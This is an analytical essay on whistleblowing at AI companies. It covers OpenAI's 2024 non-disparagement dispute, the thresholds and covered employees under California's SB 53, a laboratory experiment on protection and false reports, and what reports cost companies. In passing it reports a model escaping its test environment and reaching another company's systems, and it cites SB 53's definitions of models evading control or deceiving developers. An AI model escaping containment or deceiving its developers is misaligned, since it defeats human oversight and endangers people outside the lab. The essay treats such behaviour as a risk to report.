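# Whistleblower reporting at AI companies: finding serious wrongdoing while limiting disruption to the business

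## What whistleblowing is and why AI companies are a hard case

Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices there to someone who may be able to stop them. Most researchers use some version of this definition, which covers both an accountant who tells the audit committee about false invoices and a civil servant who hands files to a newspaper. In the United States, much of whistleblowing law followed financial scandals. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies became prominent in the discussion in 2024, after a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

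A person who raises such a concern is a reporter, whether or not they legally count as a whistleblower. Reporters have three routes. An internal report goes to someone inside the company or to a hotline run for it. An external report goes to a public authority or another outside body entitled to receive the information. A public disclosure goes to the press or the public.

*Internal Reporting*, a guide from the business-ethics research group Ethical Systems, says that the great majority of whistleblowing cases start inside the organization, and that these employees don't want bad publicity for their employer. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist writes that almost all his sources had raised the matter informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel before they came to him. This is one journalist's experience, and he never meets the people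 who gave up earlier.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company helps test models before release. Under the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing and containing dangerous capabilities, a model that completes more than 10 of 100 test tasks in dangerous biology may not launch without extra safeguards. The engineer remembers a score of 14, but the summary that executives will use to approve the launch, which is nine days away, gives the score as 6. Someone may have changed the number to keep the launch on schedule. Or the team may have found that the automatic grader was passing wrong answers, fixed it and properly rescored the run. Five people had access to the results, and the engineer cannot tell which explanation is true.

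Real launches have come under similar pressure. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Charles Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report that the company's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. The altered score described earlier is invented and was not part of that allegation.

### Disagreement, incident reports and leaks

If the engineer accepts the score of 6 but thinks a limit of 10 is too lax, she disagrees with a decision, but nobody has necessarily done anything wrong. OpenAI (2024) separated disagreement from misconduct in its first published reporting policy, which sent alleged misconduct to investigators and complaints about strategy, research plans or launches to the teams in charge of them. The two are harder to separate in AI safety than in accounting, because a launch can be both a business decision and the danger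 that someone wants to report.

Incident reporting, unlike whistleblowing, records that something went wrong, often as a routine duty and without accusing anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whistleblower protection, which brings out information that developers have not disclosed, from adverse event reporting, which tracks the harms that AI systems cause once they are in use. When the engineer logs a broken grader, she is filing an incident report, but if her manager tells her to delete the entry, she has something to blow the whistle on.

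A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the reason for it. An employee who tells a journalist the launch date leaks without exposing wrongdoing, whereas one who provides proof of the altered score makes a public disclosure, which the company may well also call a leak. OpenAI (2026) lists media leaks as misconduct in its current policy, but tells staff in the European Union that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action. Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure by calling its source a disgruntled employee, but this does little to discredit the disclosure, because someone with a grudge can still have accurate evidence.

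### The events of 2024

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity units, which vest (become the employee's own) over time. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing all their vested equity. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

In the covering letter to exit papers that have since become public, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Those who signed promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation, and to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone but their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI could establish a breach, it was entitled to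 take back the units and recover its legal fees. Signatories also gave up existing claims against the company, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing, except those that no one can legally waive.

The agreement affected the three routes differently. It heavily penalized public disclosure. It still formally allowed external reports. Under paragraph 5, departing employees could give information to any state or federal agency, but they waived any money they might receive if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Internal reports are of limited use to someone who has already left.

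Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated that this was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later, and that he did not yet know what he would want to say. The terms therefore attached a financial cost to speech in general, well before anyone had a particular wrong to report.

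Altman apologised within days. In posts reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo then reported that, according to documents leaked to Vox, he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature is evidence that he approved the papers, but he may not have read or remembered the clause. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but this hardly lessened its effect on staff, because an employee deciding whether to speak could not have known that the company never would.

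According to CNBC, which saw the memo, the company told former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee, and that it would drop those terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

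An open letter followed on 4 June. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
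3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which these people may also raise concerns with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first, but until then they should keep their freedom to go public. A company and a worried employee may disagree about whether a hotline is adequate, and the signatories don't specify who would decide.

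On 1 July, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and has rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators. The letter concerned a formal complaint they had filed, which called the company's non-disclosure agreements illegally restrictive. Grassley told the Associated Press that OpenAI's practices appeared to chill whistleblowers' right to speak up and to be compensated for doing so. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The exit papers gave each side some support. Paragraph 5 allowed departing employees to go to government agencies, but paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any "proprietary information". Someone reading the document without a lawyer could easily have thought that paragraph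 12 took precedence.

OpenAI told senators at the end of July that it would not enforce non-disparagement terms against current or former employees, again with the exception for mutual agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It had opened an anonymous hotline in April, before the Vox article, and it published its reporting policy in October. These steps mostly meet the letter's first principle but only partly meet the second. The company has changed little on the fourth. When it introduced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) kept the ban on revealing trade secrets, subject to the legal right to make protected disclosures. Employees' freedom to speak also remains in dispute. In October 2026 three dismissed employees said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said that they had mishandled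 sensitive information, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

### What is unusual about AI companies

The signatories of the open letter said ordinary whistleblower law would not help them because it concentrates on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared broke no law. Sayidali and colleagues give a later example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for stronger protection, but the gap they describe follows from how most of these laws define a protected report. Legislators have begun to narrow it, for example with California's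 SB 53, which covers some warnings of catastrophic risk. The engineer's case is borderline. If the safety framework is a voluntary promise, altering a score might break only that promise, unless the company has also made a false statement to investors or a regulator.

The evidence is also hard to judge. An outside auditor can check whether an invoice is false, but deciding whether a biology test was rescored soundly requires understanding the tasks, the grader and the model, and most of the people who understand them are on the team in question. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI calls assessing safety concerns "a high context endeavor" and prefers that staff raise them first in ordinary working discussions. That is sensible when colleagues are honest and have overlooked something, but it fails if the colleague who understands the test is the one who changed the score.

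The evidence is also often secret, sometimes for good reason. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger amount of confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. By his definitions, details of how the model works would be trade secrets, but the two scores are confidential and hardly trade secrets. Companies have not always made this distinction. OpenAI's exit papers counted staffing, practices and even "philosophies" as proprietary information. The Information reports that AI companies have since lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That worry is legitimate for model designs but much weaker for test scores.

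Small teams also make AI companies a hard case. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He was a critic who had left the company himself, but a source had also told CNBC in May that OpenAI had disbanded its long-term risk team a year after announcing it. When few people do the work, each departure removes someone who could have noticed a problem or confirmed a colleague's suspicion. A small team also makes it hard to hide who spoke. If a report mentions the score of 14, only five people could have been the source, and the other four may guess who it was.

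Drug companies also hold secret data that few outsiders can interpret, but they must submit trial results to a regulator before they can sell a drug. The signatories of the open letter complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments. Those obligations have grown since 2024, but a model can be dangerous while a company is still using it only internally, when employees may be the only people able to see the danger.

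### Two ways to fail

A company's reporting process can fail by missing a case, which means leaving real wrongdoing in place because nobody reports it or because someone wrongly dismisses the report. It can also fail by disrupting the business through delay, lost staff time, leaks and unfounded suspicion. False alarms, which are reports that prove unfounded on investigation, are the obvious source of needless disruption, but they need not cause much if someone can check them quickly and discreetly. A true report can also cause more disruption than necessary if the company handles it badly.

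In the engineer's case, the company misses the wrongdoing if she says nothing for fear of losing her job, or if she tells a manager who made the change himself. AIWI, a campaign group that supports AI whistleblowers, says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting policies. People in that position have little reason to report. But if the team really did repair the grader, and the company cancels the launch and questions five people as suspects, it loses weeks and perhaps a good colleague even though the number was correct. Executives have this outcome in mind when they fear, as Transformer puts it, that whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable.

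Measures against one failure can worsen the other. A rule that any report stops a launch would catch the altered score, but it would also let one mistaken or malicious person halt sound work. Demanding proof before investigating will reduce false alarms, but the company will turn away the engineer, who only remembers a number. Requiring reporters to give their names discourages invented accusations but also frightens honest people. Keeping the test data within the team protects secrets but leaves the check to the people under suspicion.

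Reducing one risk does not always increase the other by the same amount. A qualified person from another team might rescore the saved answers in a day, which would reduce both. A company that suppresses reports to avoid disruption may only postpone it. According to Ethical Systems, when organisations punish internal reporting, bad practices typically get worse until someone feels bound to go to the press or a government agency. By then the model may have been on sale for months, and the company can no longer check the score quietly.

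## Which concerns should be reportable

Another team can rescore the engineer's test only if someone first accepts that her concern is worth checking. Companies and legislatures set thresholds that determine which concerns an employee may raise through a given route, and often whether the law protects her if her employer punishes her for raising them. These thresholds range from a breach of law to any safety concern that an employee honestly holds.

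### From broken laws to honest worries

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone at work with the authority to investigate or correct it. The reporter and the investigator can both look up the rule in question. But the threshold is narrow, so the law doesn't protect an employee who warns about the release of a dangerous model if no rule forbids it.

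A somewhat broader threshold is a breach of the company's own safety framework. If the engineer's company launched a model that scored 14 without adding extra safeguards, it would break its promise whether or not the model ever hurt anyone. Such a breach is fairly easy to check, but because the company writes the framework, it decides what its employees can report. Employees of a company that promises little would have few breaches to report, and making breaches reportable may tempt a company to write a vaguer framework.

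Other thresholds depend on the danger itself, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The most demanding is a "catastrophic risk", which California's law on frontier AI defines by a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. New York's general whistleblower law sets no such minimum. It covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety, which include significant harm to even one person, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. In ordinary language, a danger is substantial if it is serious and not far-fetched, and specific if the reporter can point to what would cause the harm. For example, an employee who has watched a particular model help a tester plan a poisoning has identified a specific danger, while one who fears that AI in general will end badly has not.

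The broadest threshold covers any safety concern an employee raises in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in their report for California's governor that policymakers consider protecting more than reports of lawbreaking, and pointed to good-faith reporting of cybersecurity risks as a model. Their example was a company that releases an AI model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal.

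A concern can meet one of these thresholds without meeting another. For example, a company can breach its framework by publishing a document late, which endangers nobody, or endanger thousands of people while fully complying with a weak framework.

### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, combines several of these thresholds. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects reports that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and reports that the developer has violated the Act's transparency rules.

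For a risk to be catastrophic, it must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from the company's developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The model must be likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. All of that harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

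1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

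The Act has two versions of this definition. The one for the company's disclosure duties covers frontier models, while the one for employees covers any foundation model. Someone who works for a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models, even where the company has no duty to publish anything about it. But the Act is much stricter than New York's law in another respect. Employees in both states must identify a substantial and specific danger, and a Californian who relies on the danger provision must also connect it to a catastrophe.

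The second kind of report helps the engineer more. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so one that breaks its framework now also breaks state law. The Act also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids the largest from misleading anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. If the engineer's company is one of the largest developers, a launch that relied on a falsified 6 would probably violate the Act.

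But the launch is still nine days away, and the Act protects reports that a developer "has violated" its rules. Before the launch, she may have to argue that the model already poses a catastrophic risk, or that the framework required accurate test records and the company has already failed to keep them. Waiting until after the launch would strengthen her legal position but make her report much less useful.

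### Which companies and which people

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to both groups, but only large frontier developers must comply with a published framework and run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

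Published lists of the companies covered by the Act quickly went out of date. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, were thought to exceed the computing threshold, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, although Anthropic had already described itself as a frontier developer and published a compliance framework under the Act. By late 2026, the Act's obligations applied to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, among others. The first three easily pass the revenue test, and xAI probably does too, because affiliates' revenue counts.

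SB 53 creates no public register of the companies it covers, and outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power a company has used. Even a researcher at a smaller lab may not know whether its latest training run passed 10²⁶ operations, and so whether the Act protects her. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting the Act into practice, treats which companies the law should cover as an open design choice. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether people outside a company could verify that it is covered.

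Even at a company that clearly qualifies, only a "covered employee" may use the danger provision. The Act defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
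- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

LawAI sees two possible readings of "responsible". The broad one covers nearly everyone in information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. The narrow one covers only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them. The engineer should qualify under either reading, since she tests models for dangerous biological capabilities. A salesperson who saw the message ordering someone to change the score would not qualify under either.

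The salesperson could still report that the company had broken the Act. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees it does not cover. So the whole workforce can report a false safety statement, but only those SB 53 covers can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

The Act also has an odd gap. Employees are covered because they are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but as LawAI notes, the Act doesn't protect a warning merely because it concerns that risk. Suppose a security specialist believes that thieves could copy a frontier model's weights and use them in a way that would kill ten people. If this happened, the company would have to notify the state, but the danger provision doesn't protect her earlier warning, because ten deaths are too few for a catastrophic risk.

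SB 53 doesn't protect contractors. An earlier draft covered them, but according to *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments took them out, along with outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The state's general whistleblower law doesn't cover contractors either, although LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong for employees, who gained real rights, but it is fair enough for contractors. A contractor who has spent three months trying to get weapons advice out of a model knows as much about the risks as safety staff do, and their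 expertise is one reason for limiting danger reports to safety staff.

### Hard cases

Suppose a covered employee believes that a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would kill 49 people. This isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths, a threshold LawAI calls unprecedented. The threshold may exclude fewer concerns than it seems to, because death tolls can seldom be predicted exactly and the Act requires only a foreseeable and material risk of passing 50. An attack that would kill 49 people in a half-empty station could foreseeably kill 80 at rush hour, and a good lawyer could probably argue that this meets the standard. But the employee has to decide whether to report before any lawyer makes that argument, and if she reads the statute by herself, she may conclude that her concern is too small.

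The single-incident requirement is harder to argue around. A model acting on its own might steal small sums from millions of accounts over a year, taking more than $1 billion in total. The company could argue that these were millions of separate incidents, each far below the limit. LawAI gives the similar example of a model that creates a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. The list of pathways also excludes some large harms. If a criminal directs a model to disable a hospital network, the attack falls outside the second pathway, however many patients die, because a human is in charge of it. Under New York's standard, an employee who foresaw the deaths in these examples could report the danger if it was specific enough. The thefts would not qualify, because that standard covers dangers to public health or safety, not purely financial losses.

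If the engineer's only objection is that the limit of 10 is too lax, she has no breach to report. Her concern is protected only if she reasonably believes that the launch itself creates a catastrophic risk. Preferring more caution doesn't meet that test. She may well meet it if she has run a new experiment in which the model gave expert-level help despite its low score, even though the company has followed every step of its framework. A good-faith threshold would let her raise either concern. That seems right inside the company, which ought to hear objections to its limits, but a state attorney general could do little with a complaint about caution in general.

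A misleading public statement is easier to handle because nobody has to estimate casualties. If the company announces that its model passed every biology test, while staff know about the 14 and have no sign that anyone fixed the grader, any employee with reasonable cause can report this to the attorney general. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so it may not be in breach if its executives honestly relied on the altered summary. The employee would still be protected, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation.

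### Good faith and reasonable belief

Good faith means honestly believing what one reports. Reasonable belief also requires that an ordinary person with the same information could believe it. The engineer's belief that something may be wrong meets both standards, because she remembers seeing a different score. Suppose a colleague notices only that someone edited the summary at midnight, and sincerely concludes that the company is hiding a weapons risk. He is acting in good faith, but a late edit is weak evidence for such a serious conclusion.

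SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the internal channel than for protection against retaliation. A large frontier developer must let covered employees use its anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". The colleague may therefore use the channel as the legislature intended and still, as LawAI points out, have no claim under that ban if the company identifies and dismisses him. The Act doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try to identify anonymous reporters, and there may be few candidates when only covered employees can use the channel.

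Having two standards makes some sense, because reading a weak report takes a company fairly little effort, whereas protecting the employee who wrote it restricts how the company can manage its staff. But an employee deciding whether to report can't know how a court will later judge his evidence. If he is cautious, he will apply the stricter standard to himself, and the company will never receive the weak reports that the good-faith channel was supposed to collect, some of which will be correct. A legislature could fix this by protecting every good-faith report made inside the company, while still requiring reasonable cause for reports to the authorities.

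### The case for a narrow scope and for a broad one

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53's whistleblower section in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They argued that employers and employees both know what counts under existing law, because it protects reports of illegal conduct, while people doing research in a new field may disagree significantly about which actions are risky at all. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects reports of substantial dangers to public health, which is doubtful, since that Act mainly concerns fraud against investors. Their main argument is stronger, because if any disagreement about risk can become a protected report, managers may start to treat ordinary technical arguments as legal threats. LawAI also lists better-informed reports as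 an advantage of limiting danger reports to those made by people who work on safety.

The case for a broad scope is that an employee usually sees only part of a problem. An engineer might know that a score changed, but to decide whether the change amounts to a catastrophic risk, she would have to estimate how much the model helps an attacker, how many people would try an attack, and how many would die in one incident. Even the company's risk assessors, who have the data, would struggle to make these estimates. LawAI worries that this difficulty will keep employees silent.

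Managers mostly fear what follows from a report, such as a stopped launch or an employee they can no longer dismiss, while critics of narrow laws mostly fear that nobody will hear the concern at all. So a company can give almost any concern an initial review without letting each one delay a launch. The estimate of casualties can then wait until someone with access to the data can make it.

### An experiment on protection and false reports

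The fear that easy protection invites false reports is hard to test in real companies, where researchers seldom know how much wrongdoing has gone undetected. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested it in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg with about 650 people, nearly all students. In each of 30 rounds, the computer put participants into groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who could only suffer losses. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule that protected the third party. The employee saw whether the employer had broken the rule and could ask the prosecutor to investigate either way. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report. An investigation always revealed the truth, and an employer found guilty paid a fine of 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a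 wage of 40 points.

Half of the employees were less productive than the replacements the employer could hire, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whatever they reported. The main comparison was between a version with no protection and one in which any report, true or false, made dismissal impossible. Another version protected employees only if an investigation confirmed their report.

| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
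|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Share of reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% | 79% |

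When employees were protected for making any report, they reported more real misbehaviour, but less productive employees also made false reports to save their jobs. Prosecutors responded by investigating less. As a result, the share of misbehaviour that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%, and employers did not misbehave significantly less often.

The payoffs explain part of this. A prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer and nothing for ignoring a report about one. If the employer was guilty, the prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating and 20 for doing nothing. If p is the share of reports that are true, investigating is worthwhile when 10p + 20(1 − p) is less than 20p, which is when p is above two-thirds. The share was 71% without protection, just above that threshold. It fell to 58% with protection, so a prosecutor who knew this and cared only about points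 would have ignored every report.

But false reports can't be the whole explanation. When only confirmed reports brought protection, 76% of reports were true, yet prosecutors investigated just 79% of them. They investigated the same proportion when any investigation brought protection, whatever it found, although only 54% of reports were then true. In the 2017 version of their paper, Mechtenberg and colleagues concluded that stricter, "fact-based" protection would ease the problem. By 2020 they no longer thought that false claims alone explained it, and suggested that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when protection exists.

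Protection worked somewhat better when Mechtenberg and colleagues made replacements no more productive than the weaker employees, which gave employers less reason to dismiss anyone. The share of employers who misbehaved when paired with a weaker employee fell from 50% to 32%. The share of reports that were investigated still fell, from 94% to 65%.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many false reports an AI company should expect. In the laboratory, a false report carried no penalty and guaranteed the employee's job for that round. Real whistleblowers risk their reputations and future employment, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false claims outside the laboratory. SB 53 also gives weaker protection than the experiment did, because a company may still dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons. The fall in investigations seems more likely to happen at AI companies too, because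 a compliance team that believes staff report colleagues to protect their own jobs may stop reading reports carefully, whether or not the belief is true.

The belief standard should not require a report to prove correct. The engineer doesn't know why the score changed, so under such a rule she would be risking her job on an explanation she can't check, and she might well keep quiet. In the experiment, the rule removed most false reports and hardly any true ones, but the employees there knew for certain whether their employer was guilty. The experiment also doesn't show whether good faith or reasonable belief is the better standard, because its false reports were deliberate lies, which neither is meant to protect.

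A reasonable-belief standard is easier to apply than a test of sincerity, because an investigator can't observe whether a reporter is sincere but can ask what she saw, in which file and on what date. Someone who invented a concern will often struggle to answer, while an engineer with a real concern can answer without proving that anyone did wrong.

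## What reports cost a company and what they save it

Asking the engineer what she saw takes perhaps an hour, but an investigator also has to find the files, someone from another team has to rescore the answers, and five colleagues may have to explain what they did and when. In the nine days before a launch, the people who understand the test are also the hardest to spare.

If the check takes longer than nine days, the company must either launch with the question open or postpone. Each day of delay costs revenue, and some customers may sign with a competitor. A check that finishes in time doesn't delay the launch, so the same report can cost the company much more if it arrives a week later, when less time is left to check it.

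Secrets are more likely to leak as more people handle a report. Two people reading an internal report add little risk, but a public disclosure may reveal details of the model unrelated to the altered score.

Reports also cast suspicion on named people, some of them innocent. Rodrigues (2022) describes employers' fear that vengeful former staff will use whistleblower laws to force innocent bosses to defend themselves. She compares the problem to Blackstone's ratio, the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But the maxim concerns punishment, and asking someone how he repaired a grader hardly punishes him if few people know he was asked. A company can therefore tolerate many more false alarms when it is only asking questions than a court can tolerate wrongful convictions.

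Colleagues may stop speaking freely if they think any message could become evidence. Safety researchers do much of their work by arguing in writing, and if they move those arguments to phone calls, the next investigator will have fewer written records. The company's reaction can do as much damage as the report. According to an anonymous account from February 2026 listed by AIWI, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information.

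Finally, investors may lose trust in the company, which would lower its share price if it is listed or make its next fundraising harder if it is private.

### Costs of the report and costs of the wrongdoing

Not all of the expense that follows a report is business disruption. If the model really scored 14, the framework required extra safeguards before launch, and the company would have spent the same weeks adding them even if everyone had been honest. The investigation is an additional expense, but the person who changed the score made it necessary. If the correct score is 6, the interviews and any delay are costs of the report. If a manager spends a week trying to find out who complained, that expense comes from bad handling, whichever score is correct.

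Executives will find this hard to see at the time, because they learn of the report and the delay together and may blame the report for the delay. Studies of what reports cost have a similar problem. They mostly cover companies that had both an allegation and some real wrongdoing, which makes it hard to separate the cost of one from the cost of the other.

### How many reports companies receive

The largest current set of figures comes from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports from 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, so it has a commercial interest in presenting frequent reporting as a sign of health. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), has no such interest, and it obtained much lower figures from a questionnaire to companies in Australia.

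| | NAVEX, 2025 | ASIC, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052 | 134 |
| Reports | 2.37 million | 8,095 |
| Median reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Substantiated | 44% (median) | 24% (average) |
| Time to close a case | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |

Part of the gap comes from differences in which companies and reports are counted. NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, whereas ASIC's 134 companies include 30 that had none. Ten reports at a company with 300 staff is 3.3 per 100 employees, so a company that small appears in the NAVEX data only if its reporting rate is high. NAVEX clients that log concerns from every source, including emails and conversations, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, against 1.06 for those that count only web and hotline reports. ASIC's substantiation rate covers only reports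 that qualify for legal protection in Australia, and ASIC warns that its figures are not directly comparable with the vendors' benchmarks.

An AI company with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year at the NAVEX median and about seven at the Australian median. If each took 40 hours of work, which is a guess, 50 reports would occupy about one full-time investigator. Few would be about dangerous models. Nearly half of the reports in the NAVEX data concern workplace conduct, such as discrimination and incivility, and only 2.3% concern accounting. Running a channel therefore routinely takes a modest amount of staff time, and the disruption executives fear comes from the occasional report that arrives just before a launch.

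A substantiation rate of 44% leaves 56% of reports unsubstantiated, including some that investigators closed because they could not find enough evidence either way. The rate varies widely with the allegation. NAVEX found that investigators substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, but only 16% of reports of retaliation, which usually depend on why a manager did something. The engineer's concern may be similarly hard to substantiate in full, because logs can probably confirm that the score changed but may not show why.

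Closing cases quickly reduces disruption, but investigators may miss wrongdoing. In ASIC's data, companies that closed cases in less than three weeks on average substantiated 15% of reports, while the slower groups of companies substantiated between 26% and 33%. Only four companies were that fast, and they may have received weaker reports, but rushed investigations could also explain their lower rate.

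### What happens after a public allegation

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, studied companies whose employees had publicly alleged financial misdeeds. Over the five days around the news, share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% when the allegation was that managers had manipulated reported earnings. For a company worth $10 billion, a 2.8% fall is $280 million in market value, far more than an investigator's salary.

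But this drop doesn't measure the cost of whistleblowing alone. Investors who learn that profits were invented will pay less for the shares however they learn it, and they also allow for likely fines and lawsuits. The larger fall after allegations about earnings suggests that investors were reacting to what the employee said, not just to the fact that someone had spoken. The companies were also more likely than others to correct their published accounts later, so at least some of the allegations probably had substance. Other bad news may have come out in the same five days, and journalists are more likely to cover a company that already looks troubled.

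Penalties raise the same difficulty. Call and co-authors compared enforcement actions for financial misreporting and estimated the penalty on the company at $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without, according to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). Whistleblowers may have helped regulators prove more, or they may have come forward mainly in the worst cases. The researchers also urged caution because a few very large penalties skew the data. Kuvvet later challenged their results in a replication, and much of the disagreement was over how to treat those outliers, according to *What happens when frauds are outed because of whistleblowing?* (2019), a blog discussion of the dispute.

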